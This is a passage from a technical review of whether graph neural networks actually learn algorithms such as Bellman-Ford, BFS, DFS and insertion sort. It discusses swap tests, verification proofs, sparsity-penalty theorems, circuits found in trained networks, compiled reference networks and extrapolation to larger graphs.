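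A researcher can also test an alignment map on new inputs, provided that they differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. In the task with two people, the maps of Sutter and colleagues failed on sentences with unfamiliar names, which suggests that the maps had memorised names. In other experiments, flexible maps also worked on test inputs, but these resembled the training inputs. For shortest paths, a researcher could fit the map on small random graphs and then test it on trees, grids and larger graphs, with different source nodes.

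Repeating the analysis on networks trained with other random seeds helps distinguish the features of one network from those of the training method. Researchers should also run the same analysis on untrained networks, which ought to fail, and on networks known to run the algorithm, which ought to pass. The latter can be compiled networks or networks trained with the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which uses interchange interventions during training to give a network the causal structure of a chosen algorithm.

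### Proofs over a range of inputs

Swaps test only a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues obtain their guarantees by feeding the same input to the full network and to a copy of the circuit. Verification software then searches for an input at which the two outputs differ by more than a permitted amount δ. If it proves that none exists, then

| circuit(z) − network(z) | ≤ δ   for every z within a distance ε of a chosen input

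If a network consists only of weighted sums and ReLUs, software can in principle decide exactly whether a component carries out a particular algorithm. A minimum can be written with the same operations, so the method could also apply to a Bellman-Ford GNN on a fixed graph.

The number of proofs needed depends on how small the circuit has to be. The number needed to guarantee that no single component can be removed can grow with the square of the network's size, which is roughly 330 million for the 18,240 connections in He and colleagues' network. Trying to remove each connection once in a single pass takes 18,240 proofs. A binary search takes about 15, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one indispensable component.

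These proofs compare a circuit with its own network, so they don't show which algorithm the circuit runs. A researcher could replace the copy of the circuit with the hand-built Bellman-Ford network and use the software to compare the distances after every round, for all edge weights in a range such as 0 to 10. Letting the distance stored at node a vary over the same interval in both networks would turn the swap test into a proof about every swap of that kind. The proof would still require a reliable alignment that gives the trained network's state for each distance. Each proof would also cover only one graph, because adding an edge changes the messages.

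## Has a trained network been shown to implement Bellman-Ford?

Trained networks have been shown to implement Bellman-Ford in a narrow case. Small GNNs with minimum aggregation can learn to carry out two rounds of the algorithm if training penalises non-zero weights. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that any such network with a low enough loss on a small set of graphs must be running the algorithm. They then trained such a network and found a circuit of exactly the size the proof predicts.

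### A network with five parameters

Nerem and colleagues begin with a network so small that the training data leave no room for another solution. It performs one round:

new h(v) = ReLU( c × min over neighbours u of ReLU( p × h(u) + q × w(u,v) + r ) + t )

Every node has a self-loop of weight 0. The network carries out an exact round of Bellman-Ford if c is positive, cp = cq = 1 and cr + t = 0. Many settings meet these conditions, such as p = q = 2, c = 1/2 and r = t = 0.

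The training set has eight paths. Four of them are single edges with different weights, and the source is at one end. If an edge has weight a, the correct answer at the other end is a. As long as the minimum selects the source's message and neither ReLU returns 0, the network's answer is

cq × a + (cr + t)

This is a straight line in a, so two correct answers are enough to fix its slope at 1 and its intercept at 0. The other two edges are needed because the minimum could select the wrong message for one value of a, and the inner ReLU could return 0 for another. Neither could happen for two values of a, because the answer would then be the same for two different weights. Four two-edge paths, which start with one round of Bellman-Ford already done, determine p in the same way.

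The result also holds approximately. If the error at every node of the eight paths is below ε/20, then on any graph the network's output for a true distance d lies between (1 − ε)d − ε and (1 + ε)d + ε. For example, training errors below 0.005 guarantee an output between 8.9 and 11.1 for a true distance of 10. When Nerem and colleagues trained this network, its parameters converged to values that satisfy the three equations.

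### The theorem for larger networks

A network with thousands of parameters could fit eight paths in many ways that have nothing to do with Bellman-Ford. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss:

loss = average absolute error + η × number of non-zero parameters

Suppose a network has L rounds, its message and update functions each have m layers, and it has to learn K steps of Bellman-Ford, where K is at most L. Let M be the number of training nodes that the source can reach, and let S = mL + mK + K. The theorem applies if η is below 1/(2MS) and the loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, where ε is smaller than η. Then for every node v of every graph,

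(1 − Mε) × d(v) ≤ output(v) ≤ (1 + Mε) × d(v)

where d(v) is the distance after K steps of Bellman-Ford. The proof in the appendix ends with 2Mε in place of Mε, which doubles the permitted error but leaves the argument intact. Because ε has to be below 1/(2MS), Mε is always below 1/(2S). For S = 10, every output is therefore within 5% of the correct value, or within 10% if one goes by the appendix.

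The theorem applies to graphs of any size, as long as their edge weights aren't negative and add up to less than the number that stands in for infinity. It covers only K steps, so it excludes paths with more than K edges.

For K = 2, most of the required training graphs are paths with three edges. The first edge has a weight from 0 to 4, and the other two have weight 0, except that one of them may have weight 5. This gives 15 paths, each of which starts with one step of Bellman-Ford already done. The set also contains a single edge, a two-edge path and a six-node graph that has a special role in the proof.

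### How the proof works

The proof first counts the weights that Bellman-Ford needs. Each of the L update functions has m layers and needs one weight in each layer to carry a number through, for a total of mL. Each of the K message functions also needs one weight per layer, which adds mK. Its first layer needs one more, because it reads both the neighbour's distance and the edge weight, and this adds K. For two rounds, two steps and two-layer functions, the total is

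S = mL + mK + K = 4 + 4 + 2 = 10

In their main experiment, Nerem and colleagues used functions with 64 hidden neurons and passed eight numbers per node from the first round to the second. He and colleagues used the same sizes. Leaving out the constant terms, the weights divide up like this:

| Part of the network | Weights available | Non-zero weights needed |
|---|---|---|
| Message function, round 1 | 4,224 | 3 |
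| Update function, round 1 | 4,672 | 2 |
| Message function, round 2 | 4,672 | 3 |
| Update function, round 2 | 4,672 | 2 |
| Total | 18,240 | 10 |

The next step is to show that fewer weights can't work. The six-node graph has two parallel tracks, v₀–v₁–v₂ and u₀–u₁–u₂. Edges along each track have weight 0, and edges of weight 1 join v₀ to u₁, u₀ to v₁, v₁ to u₂ and u₁ to v₂. With v₀ as the source, v₂ has distance 0 and u₂ has distance 1. A network that uses only edge weights can't distinguish v₂ from u₂, because each has one edge of weight 0 and one of weight 1. Using only the neighbours' values doesn't work either, because both nodes have the same two neighbours. A round that uses both kinds of information can separate v₁ from u₁, and a second such round can separate v₂ from u₂. Both message functions therefore need all three of their weights.

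The single edge likewise rules out any update function that always returns the same value. Such a function would make the two ends of the edge identical and keep them identical, although their distances differ.

η is small enough that the penalty for all ten weights is less than 1/(2M). A network that gives the same output to two nodes whose true distances differ by 1 has an average error of at least 1/M, so leaving out a necessary weight adds more error than it removes in penalty. An eleventh weight would add another η to the penalty, which is more than the permitted ε. A network that meets the theorem's condition therefore has exactly ten non-zero weights, and all its constant terms are 0.

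With so few weights, each round reduces to

new h(v) = μ × min over neighbours u of [ h(u) + ν × w(u,v) ]

and each round has its own μ and ν. On a three-edge path with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the answer at the far end is

μ₁μ₂ × w₁ + μ₁μ₂ν₁ × w₂ + μ₂ν₂ × w₃

The correct answer is w₁ + w₂ + w₃. Varying one weight at a time shows that all three coefficients must be close to 1. The minimum might select a wrong message on some paths, but this can spoil at most two of the five values of w₁ when the other weights are 0, and at most two when one of them is 5. So the two cases can be validly compared at one or more values of w₁.

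These equations leave one number free. If μ₁ is 2, then μ₂ is 1/2, ν₁ is 1 and ν₂ is 2, and the network stores doubled distances after the first round. On the four-node graph used earlier, with source s, it gives:

| Node | Bellman-Ford, round 1 | Network, round 1 | Bellman-Ford, round 2 | Network, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1,000 | 2,000 | 7 | 7 |

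Apart from this change of scale, the network's internal steps match the parallel version of Bellman-Ford. The proof shows much more than correct outputs, because it identifies what the network stores after each round and how it computes the next value. A researcher who swaps in first-round states from another run would have to allow for the scale, since an unscaled 6 written into node a would represent a distance of 3.

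### Training with and without the penalty

Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of non-zero weights, the L0 penalty in the theorem, because shrinking a weight from 0.3 to 0.2 doesn't change the count. Nerem and colleagues therefore trained with an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which falls as a weight shrinks. They also used squared instead of absolute error, and added eight more paths because these made training easier.

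Nerem and colleagues tested two-round networks on 200 graphs, including cycles, complete graphs and dense random graphs, with up to 200 nodes. The test error was 0.006 with the L1 penalty and 0.288 without it. The error measure is the one He and colleagues later used. Nerem and colleagues' formula sums it over a graph's nodes, but their text calls it an average, so the figures are more useful for comparing networks than as percentages.

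Both networks used minimum aggregation, so that alone was not enough to produce an accurate version of the algorithm. This is clearer in a one-round experiment, where the training error was 0.002 with and without the penalty, but the test error was 0.00008 with it and 0.212 without it.

Nerem and colleagues also ran each network once on sparse random graphs, in which nodes had about five edges. The table gives the errors for 1,000-node graphs, which were close to those for 100-node graphs.

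| Network | Steps learned | Error without L1 penalty | Error with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1 | 0.0071 | 0.00006 |
| Two rounds, one number passed between them | 1 | 0.0558 | 0.0021 |
| Two rounds, eight numbers passed between them | 2 | 0.0183 | 0.0035 |
| Two rounds, one number passed between them | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0180 |

The penalty helped in every case, but by much less in the last. Bellman-Ford needs to pass only one number per node between rounds, so this network was wide enough to implement the algorithm, but it was still about five times less accurate than the wider one. An architecture that is only just wide enough for the algorithm may be harder to train.

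Unlike an L0 penalty, an L1 penalty also shrinks useful weights a little along with useless ones. Gradient descent with L1 tends to leave useless weights tiny rather than exactly 0, and an L0 penalty is the same for a weight of 0.0001 as for a weight of 1. Anyone applying the theorem to a trained network would therefore first have to set the tiny weights to 0.

Once that is done, the theorem can be used to check a finished network, because it applies however the weights were found. Nerem and colleagues report that their penalised networks met its condition. The condition is strict. For a network with ten weights, the absolute errors summed over all the training nodes must be less than 0.05.

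### The circuit inside a trained network

He and colleagues repeated this training set-up with 20,000 passes through the data and an L1 coefficient of 0.001. They then used MINAR, their patching method, to search the trained network for a circuit. The search returned 10 of the 18,240 connections, and 10 is also the number in the theorem. On its own, this circuit does as well as the full network, with a test loss of 0.0545, and the network fails without it. Circuits from four other random starts compute the same function.

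The theorem probably doesn't cover this network, whose mean squared training error was 0.0001. The 15 three-edge paths alone have 60 nodes, and a mean squared error of 0.0001 over 60 nodes means the absolute errors total at least 0.077, above the limit of 0.05. The excess is small, and training the ten weights a little more without the penalty might remove it.

The circuit's ten weights could also show directly, without swap tests, how closely it matches Bellman-Ford. If the weights are arranged as in the table above and are all positive, and the circuit's constant terms are negligible, then μ and ν for each round are simple products and ratios of those weights. From μ and ν, one can calculate how far the circuit can deviate from Bellman-Ford on any graph. Test graphs would still be needed to compare the circuit with the full network, because the other 18,230 weights are small but may not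 be exactly 0.

The network became accurate before the circuit reached its final form. After about 1,000 passes, the full network did well on the test graphs, but the smallest circuit that He and colleagues report from that stage had 73 connections and a loss of 0.0578. After 2,000 passes, the circuit had 31 connections and a loss of 0.0565. The final 10 connections worked on their own only after about 3,000 passes.

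He and colleagues concluded that the 63 connections that later disappeared were a necessary part of the early circuit, and that the penalty gradually condensed a working solution. The alternative is that those connections belonged to a cruder method, such as memorising the training graphs. Researchers have found leftover circuits of that kind in other networks. The early circuit may already have been running Bellman-Ford in a more roundabout way, but neither the theorem nor the short calculation from ten weights applies to a circuit with 73. Swap tests on the early network could check whether it was. The test loss can't settle this because it barely changed between the two stages.

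### How much did the design supply?

A sceptic could say that Nerem and colleagues, and later He and colleagues, built most of Bellman-Ford into their networks before training began. The architecture applies one rule at every node, repeats it for the right number of rounds and takes the minimum. The inputs are the algorithm's starting values, 0 at the source and a large number elsewhere. Some training graphs start partway through the algorithm, which gives the network examples of intermediate states. The penalty favours the solution with the fewest weights, and the training graphs were chosen so that this solution is Bellman-Ford.

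Training still has to make the network add the neighbour's distance and the edge weight in equal proportion, keep the scale consistent between rounds and remove everything else. This is a real result of learning, because the unpenalised networks had the same minimum but did this less accurately, though it is much less than discovering the algorithm.

The built-in minimum probably matters most on unfamiliar inputs. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied ordinary ReLU networks, the kind used as message and update functions. They proved that the output of a very wide two-layer network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. In experiments, this often happened close to the edge of the training data. Such a network can learn a curved function within its training range and still be badly wrong outside it. They therefore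 proposed that GNNs extrapolate well on algorithmic tasks only when the architecture or the input features already contain the non-linear steps. They proved this for a simple case, finding the largest degree in a graph, and supported it with experiments on shortest paths and on the motion of objects under gravity.

A graph neural network with sum aggregation can approximate a minimum if its message function turns each distance d into e^(−d) and its update function takes the negative logarithm of the total. For distances of 5 and 9, this gives 4.98, close to the true minimum of 5. But the exponential and the logarithm are nonlinear, so a ReLU network that learned them on short distances would be unreliable on long ones. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) draws the same conclusion about Bellman-Ford, and notes that the networks that do extrapolate on shortest paths use a maximum or minimum,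 so they only have to learn a linear function.

He and colleagues' variant without self-loops is the best evidence that training can supply a missing step. Its update function learned to compare a node's own distance with the shortest distance available through its neighbours. The circuit needed 17 connections instead of 10, and reached its smallest form after about 18,000 passes instead of 3,000. Its test loss was 0.0599, compared with 0.0642 for the full network.

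This learned minimum is consistent with the result of Xu and colleagues. Doubling both inputs doubles the smaller one, so the function follows a straight line in every direction from the origin, and a ReLU network can extrapolate it. However, the minimum over neighbours was built into the network, so it only had to learn to compare two numbers, which is much easier than learning to find the smallest of an unknown number of messages.

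Marking the source node is just as important. Wittig and colleagues proved that no standard message-passing network can approximate shortest-path distances if the input doesn't show which node is the source. On one set of random 64-node graphs, a standard network had a test error of about 0.97, while a version that could distinguish the source had an error of 0.0035. But marking the source is an ordinary part of stating the problem, so it counts less against the claim that the network learned the algorithm than the minimum or the penalty does.

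### How far do the guarantees extend?

Wittig and colleagues also improve on the theorem for Bellman-Ford. Their version uses K + 1 training paths and a weighted L1 penalty, so gradient descent can minimise the theorem's loss directly. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, for ε below 1/2, the network's error on a true distance of d is at most ε(d + 1). But the network must have exactly K rounds and each message can contain only one number, so even more of the algorithm is built into the design. The edge weights in the training graphs and the strength of the penalty also grow exponentially with K.

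In the experiments, test error stayed at about 0.0033 on graphs from 64 to 1,024 nodes. It was 0.0053 to 0.0061 with an ordinary L1 penalty. With a penalty on squared weights, it was 0.013 to 0.037 and varied widely between training runs.

Their more general theorem covers many algorithms but gives less information about each. It requires two things. The network's output must not change too steeply as the input changes, which a penalty on the weights can ensure. There must also be a finite set of training graphs such that every possible input is close to one of them, by a suitable measure of distance between graphs. For an input x and its nearest training input x′, the error is then at most the sum of three parts:

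| network(x) − network(x′) | + | network(x′) − algorithm(x′) | + | algorithm(x′) − algorithm(x) |

The first part is small because the network's output doesn't change too quickly with its input, the second because the training loss is low, and the third because the algorithm's output doesn't change too quickly with its input either.

A finite set of examples can come close to graphs of every size when the network uses minimum aggregation. Repeating a message doesn't change the minimum, so the network can compute almost the same value for a node with a thousand neighbours as for a node with ten. But the degree of a node in a complete graph increases with every node added, so no finite set of examples comes close to every possible degree. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to networks that compute degrees by adding up messages, although such networks might still learn to do so.

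The theorem does cover Bellman-Ford for a fixed number of steps. It also covers PageRank, which scores each node's importance from its neighbours' scores. Each round of PageRank reduces the remaining error by a fixed factor, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the graph. With a factor of 0.85, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01. The theorem also covers the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The guarantee for knapsack holds for any weight limit but only for a fixed number of items, because the network needs one round per item.

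This theorem concerns only outputs, whereas Nerem and colleagues' count of the weights also rules out other ways of computing them. The general theorem shows that suitable training sets exist but doesn't give a practical way to build them.

None of these theorems about low loss guarantees that gradient descent will reach it. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* gives a guarantee for trained networks under idealised conditions. Its networks are trained on the instructions that a single node follows, written as patterns of bits, not on whole graphs, and are then run inside a GNN. The paper proves that averaging enough of these networks gives error-free execution with high probability, if the networks are infinitely wide and the graph's degrees and the algorithm's memory are bounded. The result covers BFS, DFS, Bellman-Ford and every other algorithm in which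 nodes work in rounds and exchange messages with their neighbours. However, the training data specify each instruction, so the networks learn to execute a program that someone has already written.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, also train on the algorithm's individual steps, and restrict the network to moving between a finite set of predefined states. Their networks had perfect test scores, and the restriction makes it possible to prove that the learned algorithm is correct on any input. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) instead uses a fixed rule to extract a discrete model from a trained network, and checks that model against the target algorithm. The proof applies to the extracted model, and extends to the network only under further assumptions about how closely the network follows that model.

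## Does high accuracy show that the intended algorithm was learned?

Neither high nor low accuracy shows whether a network learned the intended algorithm. The small networks that implement Bellman-Ford have a built-in minimum operation, and their training rules out most other solutions. Most networks trained on the CLRS benchmark are less constrained. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) compares networks built to run BFS and Bellman-Ford exactly with networks that learned the same tasks from data. The trained networks were often accurate, but their intermediate steps soon diverged from the algorithm's.

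### Compiling an algorithm into a graph attention network

In a compiled network, the weights come from a construction instead of from training. Saldyt and Kambhampati used a graph attention network (GAT), which gives each neighbour u of a node a score a(u) and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(u) = exp( a(u) ) / Σ exp( a(k) ), summed over all neighbours k

The node then averages its neighbours' values, using softmax to turn their scores into weights. This average can approximate a minimum if the scores fall steeply as distance rises. Suppose two neighbours' values are distances of 3 and 4. Scores of −3 and −4 give the smaller distance a weight of 0.73 and an average of 3.27, while scores of −30 and −40 give it a weight of 0.99995 and an average of almost exactly 3.

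In the smallest compiled version of Bellman-Ford, the vector at each node has four numbers:

h(v) = [ distance, visited, predecessor, identity ]

The identities are evenly spaced fractions. In the four-node example, s, a, b and c could have the identities 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. After the first round, node a holds [4, 1, 0, 0.25], because the search reached it from s at distance 4. In the second round, attention selects b, which gives a distance of 3, and the vector becomes [3, 1, 0.5, 0.25]. A node with no visited neighbours attends to itself and so keeps its old vector. The decoder converts the predecessor value of 0.5 into an answer by giving each node a score of −1,000 × |0.5 − identity|. This is 0 for b and −250 or lower for the others, so b gets nearly all the weight.

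The compiled BFS network works the same way, except that it stores no distance and selects the visited neighbour with the lowest identity. About 500 parameters are enough for either algorithm. Saldyt and Kambhampati did not compile DFS, so they had no reference network for it.

They also changed the architecture in two ways to make compilation easier. One change lets edge weights flow into the node vectors. The other adds a table of fixed scores, one for each pair of nodes, that makes nodes keep their state by default. A table learned on 16 nodes has no entries for a 17th, so the trained network can't run on larger graphs.

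*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves that any circuit of elementary operations can be compiled into a network of any architecture, with a bound on the network's size.

### Accuracy on larger graphs

Saldyt and Kambhampati trained GATs on graphs of 4 to 16 nodes, with at least 128 runs for the main results, and tested them on the benchmark's larger graphs. The table gives the average accuracy, with the best run in brackets.

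| Training | BFS | Bellman-Ford | DFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 94.8% (99.7%) | 86.6% (92.2%) | 11.8% (21.0%) |
| Without traces | 98.7% (100%) | 90.1% (91.8%) | 16.5% (20.6%) |
| BFS traces that add one neighbour at a time | 92.9% (95.6%) | – | – |
| DFS traces with only predecessors and visited nodes | – | – | 11.7% (20.8%) |

On graphs of the sizes used in training, the networks scored about 99% on all three algorithms. The DFS networks had therefore learned a rule that worked on small graphs but failed on larger ones. Testing only on small graphs would have made DFS look as well learned as BFS.

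The benchmark's larger graphs are also a limited test. Mohsenvand points out that in its 64-node Bellman-Ford graphs, the longest route in the correct answer has only 4 to 7 edges, so a network that can follow routes of at most 7 edges could get a perfect score. One of Mohsenvand's networks, trained on eleven tasks, scored 50.9% on chain-shaped graphs of 64 nodes. In those graphs, 49% of the nodes are unreachable from the source and count as correct if they point to themselves, so the network did little better than one that made every node point to itself.

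Another test that goes beyond accuracy is to change the numbers in a way that preserves every comparison the algorithm makes, so the correct predecessors stay the same. When Mohsenvand did this, a network that turns edge weights into vectors changed up to 636 of its 2,048 Bellman-Ford answers, or 31%. Some of the new numbers may have been unlike those in training, but Bellman-Ford would not have changed any answer.

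### What traces and attention reveal

Saldyt and Kambhampati measured how closely the trained networks matched the algorithm internally. They compared each network's predictions with the algorithm's trace at each step, and its attention weights with those of the compiled network.

The Bellman-Ford networks predicted the traces well only in the early steps. The BFS networks' trace predictions also went wrong quickly, even though most of their final answers were correct. The attention weights slightly resembled the compiled ones at first and then diverged. Across the trained networks, neither trace prediction nor attention similarity was strongly related to accuracy. This could partly be because nearly all the networks had similar accuracy, which left too little variation for a strong relation to appear. For instance, accuracy among the BFS networks trained without traces had a standard deviation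 of only 1 percentage point.

Poor trace predictions also don't prove that a network failed to learn the algorithm. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that a BFS network may encode the visited nodes in a form that its trace decoder can't read. Training a new probe on the later states would test this.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, followed up this work with a different algorithm, insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by moving one element at a time into place. They trained the benchmark's standard network on it for 1,000 steps. The error on final answers fell quickly, but the error on traces barely fell. They then ran the network on 64 lists of 16 numbers and applied its output decoder after every round.

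| Round | Lists that the network's state decodes as sorted | Lists that insertion sort has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
| 14 | – | 5 |
| 15 | – | 64 |

The network had the answer for half of the lists ten rounds before insertion sort finished any of them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not identify the method it used, but a fast one is available. The output is a pointer from each element to the one before it in sorted order, and every element can exchange messages with every other, so an element could find its predecessor in one round by taking the largest value smaller than its own.

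These networks seem to make little use of their traces, so it is less surprising that training without traces did no harm. The averages in the earlier table exaggerate the benefit of leaving traces out, because some of the BFS and Bellman-Ford runs with traces used different settings, such as added regularisation. The best runs with and without traces were almost equally good. But other researchers found much the same. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) reports that traces mostly lowered accuracy on larger inputs, and *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) reports competitive results without them.

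Traces can still affect how a network computes its answer. In the 2019 experiments by Veličković and colleagues, traces brought the network's steps much closer to Bellman-Ford's but barely changed its final accuracy. Those networks used maximum aggregation, and the test graphs were the same size as the training graphs, so this finding doesn't contradict the later results.

### Is the compiled network a fair standard?

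A trained network could run Bellman-Ford and still look different from the compiled version. For example, it could store each distance doubled or spread it over many neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats deciding whether two networks share an interpretation as a research problem in its own right.

Attention weights avoid some of these difficulties because they refer to nodes instead of neurons, but they are an indirect measure. Suppose a node has three neighbours and BFS has already visited the second and third. The compiled network puts all its attention on the second, which has the lower identity. Another network could give all three equal weight, get an average visited value of 2/3, and mark the node as visited because the average is above 0. It would visit the same nodes as BFS in every round, and its decoder could choose the predecessors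 at the end, but its attention would match the compiled network's poorly throughout.

The opposite can also happen, because attention weights can be similar whatever values they select. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in GNNs designed to explain each answer. The explanations can have nothing to do with how the network reaches its answer.

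A more specific objection applies to Bellman-Ford. In a standard GAT, edge weights affect the attention scores but have no direct route into the values that nodes pass on. The compiled network has such a route, but most of the trained networks did not. A standard GAT can still get edge weights into its node vectors indirectly. Suppose a node holding 0 divides its attention between itself, with a score of 0, and a neighbour holding 1, with a score of −w, where w is the edge weight. Its new value is 1/(1 + eʷ), which is 0.27 for a weight of 1 and 0.12 for a weight of 2. The node now holds a distorted form of the edge weight, and the distortion depends on how many neighbours the node has. A standard GAT could also wait to add the edge weights until the decoder, which receives them and includes a maximum of its own.

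When Saldyt and Kambhampati added the missing route, average accuracy rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best run improved only from 92.2% to 92.7%. In tiny networks with four numbers per node, the architectural changes raised the average from 39.0% to 74.4% over 1,024 random starts. The missing route therefore matters a great deal in small networks, but large ones can mostly work around it. Because a workaround would produce different attention weights, comparing those weights is less informative for large networks. Saldyt and Kambhampati also compared accuracy with how closely networks matched the algorithm, using tiny networks that had the extra route, which avoids this objection.

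Saldyt and Kambhampati also continued to train the compiled networks. Average accuracy dropped from 100% to about 81% for one algorithm and 82% for the other, although the best runs kept 97.7% and 100%. The outcome depended heavily on the order of the training data. The drop may mean only that training moves the networks away from a fragile encoding of the algorithm, not from the algorithm itself. With 64 evenly spaced identities, an error of 0.008 in the predecessor value is enough to select the wrong node. They attribute the instability to this kind of reliance on single numbers, which they call the scalar bottleneck.

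### When low accuracy hides a learned rule

A trained network that gives the wrong predecessor for 13% of nodes is not executing Bellman-Ford exactly. It may nevertheless have learned the right comparisons and lose accuracy when it combines them. If one neighbour has the best score and n others are each worse by a gap of g, softmax gives the best one a weight of

1 / ( 1 + n × exp(−g) )

If one item's score is 5 higher than each competitor's, softmax gives that item a weight of 0.91 with 15 competitors but only 0.70 with 63. A network that is precise enough on small graphs can therefore become less precise on large ones, even though what it has learned hasn't changed.

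Mohsenvand demonstrated this on a simpler task, finding the highest-priority item in a set. After training on sets of up to 16 items, a network that compared priorities internally but combined the comparisons softly was right on 42% of sets of 4,096 items. Replacing the soft combination with a hard one, without changing the weights, raised accuracy to at least 99.96%. The same change raised a standard softmax network's accuracy only from 17.6% to 36.3%, because small errors in its learned scores put close priorities in the wrong order.

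Researchers could make each node in the GATs attend only to its highest-scoring neighbour at test time. A large gain in accuracy would mean that the networks had learned which neighbour to select. If accuracy stayed the same or fell, the result would be harder to interpret, because some networks may depend on averaging.

### Why is depth-first search harder?

Saldyt and Kambhampati explain the difference between BFS and DFS by how well each algorithm can run in parallel. Their hypothesis, which they call preliminary, is that gradient descent learns algorithms in NC best. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time bounded by a power of log n, where n is the input size. BFS is in NC. Computing the order in which DFS visits nodes is P-complete, so it is outside NC unless NC contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

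Two controls tested simpler explanations for the low accuracy on DFS. DFS has longer traces, but BFS with artificially long traces still reached 92.9%. DFS traces also contain more information, but simplifying them left accuracy at 11.7%. The first control isn't decisive, because a network that largely ignores its traces can compute BFS in parallel and then hold the answer for the remaining rounds. Its success therefore doesn't show that it learned a long sequential procedure. The comparison also includes only one sequential algorithm, so some other property of DFS could explain the low accuracy.

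DFS, for example, depends heavily on telling nodes apart, because the order of the neighbours determines which one it visits next. BFS needs this order only to break ties between predecessors. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) examined DFS on star graphs, in which every leaf is attached to the same centre. Two layers of message passing mixed the features of the whole star, so a GNN could not distinguish the leaves' labels accurately.

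Another possible cause is error that builds up from round to round. Mohsenvand measured the margin by which the correct DFS parent outscored the highest-scoring wrong one, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. In a network that carried real numbers between rounds, the margin was about 15 at the depths seen in training but fell to between −0.6 and 4.4 deeper in the search tree of the 64-node graphs. Mohsenvand then built a version that reconstructs its state in every round from the input and a set of yes-or-no bits. Its margin was 10.0 near the root and 9.1 at depth 63.

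When this second network received node positions as encoded numbers, it was exact on 64-node graphs but not on 128-node graphs. When it could only compare positions, it was exact at 64, 96 and 128 nodes for all three random starts, without training on traces. Both accumulated error and node identity therefore contributed to the failures in this architecture. This architecture keeps a vector for every pair of nodes, so an ordinary GAT might not improve as much.

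Other work also suggests that sequential algorithms can be learned. The guarantee in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* covers DFS. Its construction gives each node an identifier that no other node within two edges shares, which again avoids the identity problem. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn DFS from step-by-step traces, though the proof assumes a fixed first layer and a highly symmetrical set of training graphs.

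Mylonas and Spyropoulos achieved something similar for insertion sort. Their redesigned network gives each list element one of six discrete roles and receives the result of each comparison as input. After training on lists of 16, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 correctly. But it also needed a training signal that marked the end of each inner loop, without which it sorted no lists, even at length 16.

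All four successful approaches store or write out a discrete state between steps, which prevents small errors from accumulating. However, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, whose networks also use discrete states, note the drawback that their hard attention cannot average over all neighbours in one round. Whether an algorithm can be parallelised still affects how many rounds it needs. Mohsenvand proves that no network of that design can compute the DFS order on every graph in a number of rounds bounded by a power of log n, unless NC contains every polynomial-time problem. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Saldyt and Kambhampati's hypothesis, in which sequential algorithms need more rounds and more help from the design but training can still find them.

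### An intervention that would decide

Swapping internal states would test the Bellman-Ford GATs more directly than comparing attention weights. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026) take this approach in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, using causal abstraction to test whether transformers implement the algorithms they can theoretically express.

For a GAT, the graph from the earlier swap example would work. Its edges are s–a with weight 2, s–b with weight 4, a–v with weight 3 and b–v with weight 2, so the shortest route to v goes through a. The researcher runs the network for two rounds and replaces the whole vector at a with its counterpart from a run in which s–a has weight 6. The predicted predecessor of v depends on where the network makes its choice:

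| When the researcher swaps a's vector | v chooses during message passing | The decoder chooses from stored distances | a's vector holds no distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | a | a | a |
| After round 1 | b | a | a |
| After round 2, before decoding | a | b | a |

In the second row, v compares 6 + 3 with 4 + 2 and selects b. Meanwhile, a recovers its correct distance of 2 from s, so a decoder that makes the comparison later would still select a. In the third row, v has already selected a node, and only a decoder that compares distances would be affected.

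Replacing the whole vector avoids the need for an alignment map, but the vector may contain more than a distance. A further test uses two source runs in which node a has the same distance by different routes, for example by one edge of weight 6 or by two edges of weight 3. If a transmits only its distance, both swaps should have the same effect. A trained GAT that passed these tests on many graphs would be carrying out Bellman-Ford's steps, even if its attention did not resemble the compiled pattern.

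## Do networks reuse and recombine the parts they learn?

A swap test can show that a network carries out Bellman-Ford's steps, but a subroutine also has to work in more than one place. The network could repeat a step more times than it did in training, use one component for two tasks, or combine learned parts into a procedure that wasn't in its training. Researchers have good evidence of repetition in one small network, some evidence of shared components, and very little evidence of recombination.

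### Repeating a step

Many GNNs repeat one layer by design, so repetition is informative only if it continues beyond the training length. Nerem and colleagues tested this by feeding the output of their two-round Bellman-Ford network back in as input, so three passes should equal six steps of the algorithm. They used sparse random graphs with about five edges per node.

| Nodes | No penalty, one pass | No penalty, three passes | L1 penalty, one pass | L1 penalty, three passes |
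|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0202 | 0.0617 | 0.0036 | 0.0022 |
| 500 | 0.0242 | 0.0881 | 0.0036 | 0.0029 |
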